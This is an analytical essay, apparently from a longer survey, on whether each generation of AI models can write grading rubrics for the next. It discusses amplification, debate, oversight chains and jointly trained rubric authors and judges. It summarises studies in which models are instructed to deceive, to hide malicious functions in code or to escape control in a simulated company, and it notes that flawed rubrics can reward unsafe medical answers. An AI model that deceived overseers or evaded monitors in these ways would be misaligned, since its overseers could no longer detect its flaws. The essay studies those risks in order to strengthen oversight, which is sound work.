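It is uncertain how often one model family would catch another's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and no text. Language models from three other companies repeated its wrong verdict in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The comparison covers only judges and confident errors, but rubric authors trained on similar data may well omit similar things.

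### Auditing rubrics

People can also audit a sample of the rubrics, which takes much less time than auditing answers. At five minutes each, reading the 12,519 rubrics from the medical training runs would take about 1,000 hours, while reading all 16 answers to each question would take about 17,000 hours. The saving is smaller in a benchmark such as QEDBench, where each problem has only five proofs.

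Auditing a random sample of rubrics reduces the work further. If 5% of the rubrics have a dangerous omission and the auditor always recognises one, reading 59 rubrics gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Agreement between judges cannot replace this audit. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

If the auditor is weaker than the author and recognises only one dangerous omission in five, they have to read about 300 rubrics for the same 95% chance. If no auditor would recognise the omission, no sample is large enough. A short rubric is easier to read than thousands of answers, but the auditor still needs the knowledge to notice what is missing. A fluent list of fifteen sensible criteria may also make the auditor more confident but no more accurate, as a single consultant did to the judges.

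A weaker auditor can still find omissions by writing down a few requirements before opening the rubric, since A's list would draw attention away from what it leaves out. People can also judge whether the weights reflect what they care about. For what the auditor can't check well alone, they could ask a second model to argue that the rubric lacks something important and let A reply. Using two advisers instead of one helped weak judges most when the advisers had to quote evidence that the judge could verify.

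## Can each generation of models write the rubrics for the next?

People who audit a strong author's rubrics may not know enough to notice what is missing. A trusted model nearly as capable as the author might do better, so one proposal is to extend trust in small steps. People check a modest model, that model helps check a somewhat stronger one, and so on. With rubrics, each generation of models would write the criteria for grading the next. The proposal builds on an older idea called amplification.

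### Amplification and debate

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from tasks that are too big for one person to do or to judge, such as designing a transit system. A person, H, may still be able to break such a task into parts. They write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the team made up of H and several copies of the current model, X. Training repeats three steps:

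1. H takes a question and picks a sub-question, and a copy of X answers it. H picks the next sub-question in light of that answer, and after a fixed number of them writes a final answer.
2. X learns to give the team's final answer directly, with no help.
3. The improved X replaces the old copies in the team.

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone and X can learn only H's simplest answers. Those answers then help H with slightly harder questions. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because X still has something to learn if ten copies working together do 10% better than one.

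Christiano and colleagues tested this on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. A program stood in for H and had to act only 6,000 to 24,000 times for each kind of puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But the program already knew how to split up each puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show that people can split up real tasks. The program also automatically got the correct answer to any basic question it asked, such as whether two points were connected, so every chain of reasoning ended in a fact.

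In debate, the adversarial variant, two copies of a model each propose an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018, *AI safety via debate*). The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's one experiment, a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater chose them. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may believe what they want to hear. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that an honest debater in the original scheme might need an impractical amount of computation, and design versions that avoid this.

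### Replacing the team with a rubric

In the rubric version, people already trust Model 1, and it writes the criteria. A cheaper judge uses them to score answers from the stronger Model 2, which trains on the scores. Once people trust Model 2, it writes the rubrics for Model 3. *Confirmation bias* describes a similar earlier proposal, recursive reward modelling, in which successively more capable reward models help train more powerful systems.

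Like a proof by induction, the scheme needs a sound starting point and a step that works every time. To start, people must be able to check Model 1. At each step, the author and its judge must together be better than the successor at judging the successor's answers. Otherwise the successor may have flaws that it could recognise but they could not. The training must also leave the successor trustworthy enough to take over as author.

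Rubric grading struggles to meet the requirement that the overseer judge better than its successor. In amplification, the team is more capable than any single copy of X. In rubric grading, the judge (J) is usually weaker than the author (A), and the evidence so far suggests that J's verdicts are about as reliable as A's own, except where J adds errors. If so, Model 1 with its judge oversees no better than Model 1 alone, and Model 1 is weaker than Model 2. Unless the criteria are easier to check than to meet, the scheme includes amplification's training step but not the step that makes the overseer stronger.

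Another problem is that Model 2 is scored on its answers but must then write criteria, whereas X is trained to answer questions and then answers them for H. The judges in *RubricBench* were far better at using good criteria than at writing them, so a model's good answers are weak evidence that it will write good criteria, and even weaker evidence that it will write them honestly.

An omission in one rubric can also become a requirement in the next. Suppose Model 1's bicarbonate rubric has no criterion about correcting too fast. Model 2 gets full marks for recommending all 780 mEq in four hours, and training reinforces that answer. When Model 2 writes the next rubric, it may require the full dose. If Model 3 then correctly recommends 150 mEq, it loses marks.

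Even if every part of such a system is trustworthy, the whole may not be. In a critique of amplification published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines well-meaning subagents that each carry out part of a mathematical procedure none of them understands, so they can't tell whether the whole system is using the procedure for good or evil. Similarly, a judge that grades one criterion at a time can correctly report that an answer meets every criterion and still be unable to tell whether the answer is safe.

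### What an overseer can ask that a rubric can't

Christiano and colleagues show how H might compare two designs for a transit system. H asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each, so that the team can examine those risks more closely. The questions about usefulness and cost could be rubric criteria. The question about risks leads to further questions that nobody can write in advance, because they depend on which risks turn up.

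In the bicarbonate case, an overseer could ask why the answer recommends 780 mEq and be told that the formula gives that figure. It could then ask what would happen to a patient who received that much in four hours. With a rubric, J reports that the answer used the formula correctly, and there is no follow-up question.

Amplification can also split a task into many more levels than a rubric does. If every question leads to three sub-questions, there are 81 sub-questions four levels down, and each helper may need to read only a small part of a long document. A rubric has one level, and J has to find the evidence for each criterion in the full answer.

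Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three roles that match the three parties in rubric grading. The Answerer corresponds to the evaluated model (M), the Questioner to the rubric author (A) and the Checker to the judge (J). A rubric author is a Questioner that must write all its questions before seeing any answers. They say debate has an advantage when good sub-questions are too hard for a person to find, because the opposing debater looks for the weak point. They suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. One could train a rubric author the same way, though J would still have to confirm that each supposed flaw is real.

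Some rubric designs already come closer to amplification. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three methods from 2025 that write rubrics during training from the model's own answers. The criteria can then address faults as they appear, such as the padding that fixed medical rubrics encouraged, but the rubric author still has to recognise those faults.

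A closer match would be to give each important criterion to a small team. For "the dose is safe", one copy of Model 1 could redo the arithmetic, another could look up a treatment guideline, and a third could list the possible harms. J would combine their findings and ask further questions if they conflicted. With this help, J would oversee better than it does alone. But three helpers for each of fifteen criteria would add 45 model calls per answer, so it would make sense to use them only for the few criteria on which safety depends.

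Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so if Model 1 has never learned of a danger, they could learn of it only from the guideline.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the human, aided by the model, also inspects the model itself whenever training changes it. Rubric grading evaluates only the model's answers, so it can't replace that inspection.

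### How large a capability gap can oversight bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. From the results, each model received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the opponent. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it gives the overseer's chance of winning as

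$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

A side that is 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared skill at each game with general capability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more capability no longer helps. A chain succeeds only if every overseer in it wins, so its success rate is the product of the rates for the single steps. For each game they looked for the number of steps with the highest product. The results for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general capability were:

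| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a program with a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The judge chooses between two sides, so the debate figure is barely better than chance. A random player almost never wins the other games, so those overseers had some skill, but they would still lose about nine times in ten.

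These figures are rough estimates because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the chains from the fitted lines. They also had to instruct the models to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. None of the games used rubric grading. Debate is the closest, but its judge hears arguments about the particular question and has no list of criteria.

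Nobody seems to have run such a chain from end to end since. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still cites Engels and colleagues on how oversight depends on the capability gap. Burns and colleagues did run a simpler chain in their weak-to-strong experiments, where each model learned from the labels of a slightly weaker one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that this improved weak-to-strong generalization, but none of those models was trying to evade its supervisor.

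Splitting a large gap into smaller steps is attractive because weak judges have coped with modest gaps. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reads Kenton and colleagues' results as showing that weak models can judge strong ones in some settings, but that this fails when the gap gets too large. Whether more steps help depends on how an overseer does against a model of its own level. Suppose that the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, and that both kinds of skill rise point for point with general capability. The formula then gives these chances for the whole chain:

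| Overseer's lead over an equally capable model | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

With no lead, the overseer loses more than half the time at every step, so extra steps only add chances to fail. With an 800-point lead, four steps raise the chance of success from 50% to 88%.

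For rubrics, this lead is the advantage that A and J have over M when A and M are equally capable. Nobody has measured it in Elo points, but most judges in *RubricBench* gained fewer than five percentage points from rubrics they wrote themselves. The lead is probably larger where J can run a program or consult a source. If so, a chain of rubric authors could work for software long before it works for medical advice.

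### How trust compounds

Suppose that each step has a 95% chance of producing a successor that deserves its trust. After ten steps the chance that every one has worked is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time for a ten-step chain to succeed 95% of the time. Smaller steps are individually safer, but the chain needs more of them.

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their puzzles. When a question needed one more level of splitting, the team was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level down, because several sub-answers had to be right at once. The researchers could measure this drop in accuracy because they knew the correct answers.

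The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable whatever happened before, which is doubtful. Later models may be harder to judge. If reliability starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point at each step, the chance of success after ten steps is only 37%. The steps could instead share a single cause of failure. If there is a 5% chance that every generation overlooks the same kind of flaw, and otherwise all goes well, the chance of success is still 95% after ten steps. But if the chain fails, no generation will detect the failure, because each one grades the next by criteria with the same gap. Engels and colleagues likewise warn that dependence between steps could make errors worse or better.

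A majority vote among several authors could make each step more reliable. If three authors each fail 5% of the time, independently, at least two of them fail only 0.7% of the time, and ten such steps would all succeed about 93% of the time. Three copies of one model aren't independent, though, and voting makes things worse on questions that a model usually gets wrong. If each copy is wrong on such questions 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 97% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

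### Training author and judge together

A chain of models could drift without anyone noticing if each generation is checked only by the one before. Preference labels, which record which of two answers someone judged better, might provide an outside check. Xu and colleagues' system, Rubric-ARM, uses these labels to train a rubric author and a judge together. Both start as copies of Qwen-3-8B. The author writes a rubric from the question alone, and the judge uses it to choose between two answers. The author receives a reward when the judge picks the answer labeled as better. The judge receives the same reward, plus another for going through the criteria in the required format.

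The two take turns, with one learning while the other stays fixed. The judge goes first, because an untrained author's rubrics vary so much that the author would get a very noisy signal. Average scores on a set of benchmarks that test how well a system predicts preferences were:

| Author and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, without this training | 58.9 |
| Rubric-RM, with author and judge trained separately | 70.1 |
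| Rubric-ARM, trained in turns | 74.8 |

Separate training therefore already produced most of the gain over the untrained model. Training the two together may not account for all of the remaining 4.7 points, because Rubric-RM learned by imitating examples, without rewards for correct choices.

The labels are an outside check on the author and judge, because the two lose reward if they settle on a standard that conflicts with the labels. But the labels are only as reliable as the person or model that chose them. If that labeller preferred the 780 mEq answer for its clear arithmetic, a criterion about overcorrection would lead the judge to disagree with the label, and training would teach the author to leave that criterion out.

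Each generation of models would also need fresh labels on its own answers, because judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer ones in Singh and colleagues' tests. People can supply these labels while they can still tell which answer is better. After that, if Model 2 labels Model 3's answers, the labels are no longer independent of the models. Labels that come from running a program, checking a formal proof or comparing a forecast with the outcome would stay independent. They could reveal a rubric author whose criteria fail on those tasks, but a treatment recommendation for an unusual patient may never get such a label.
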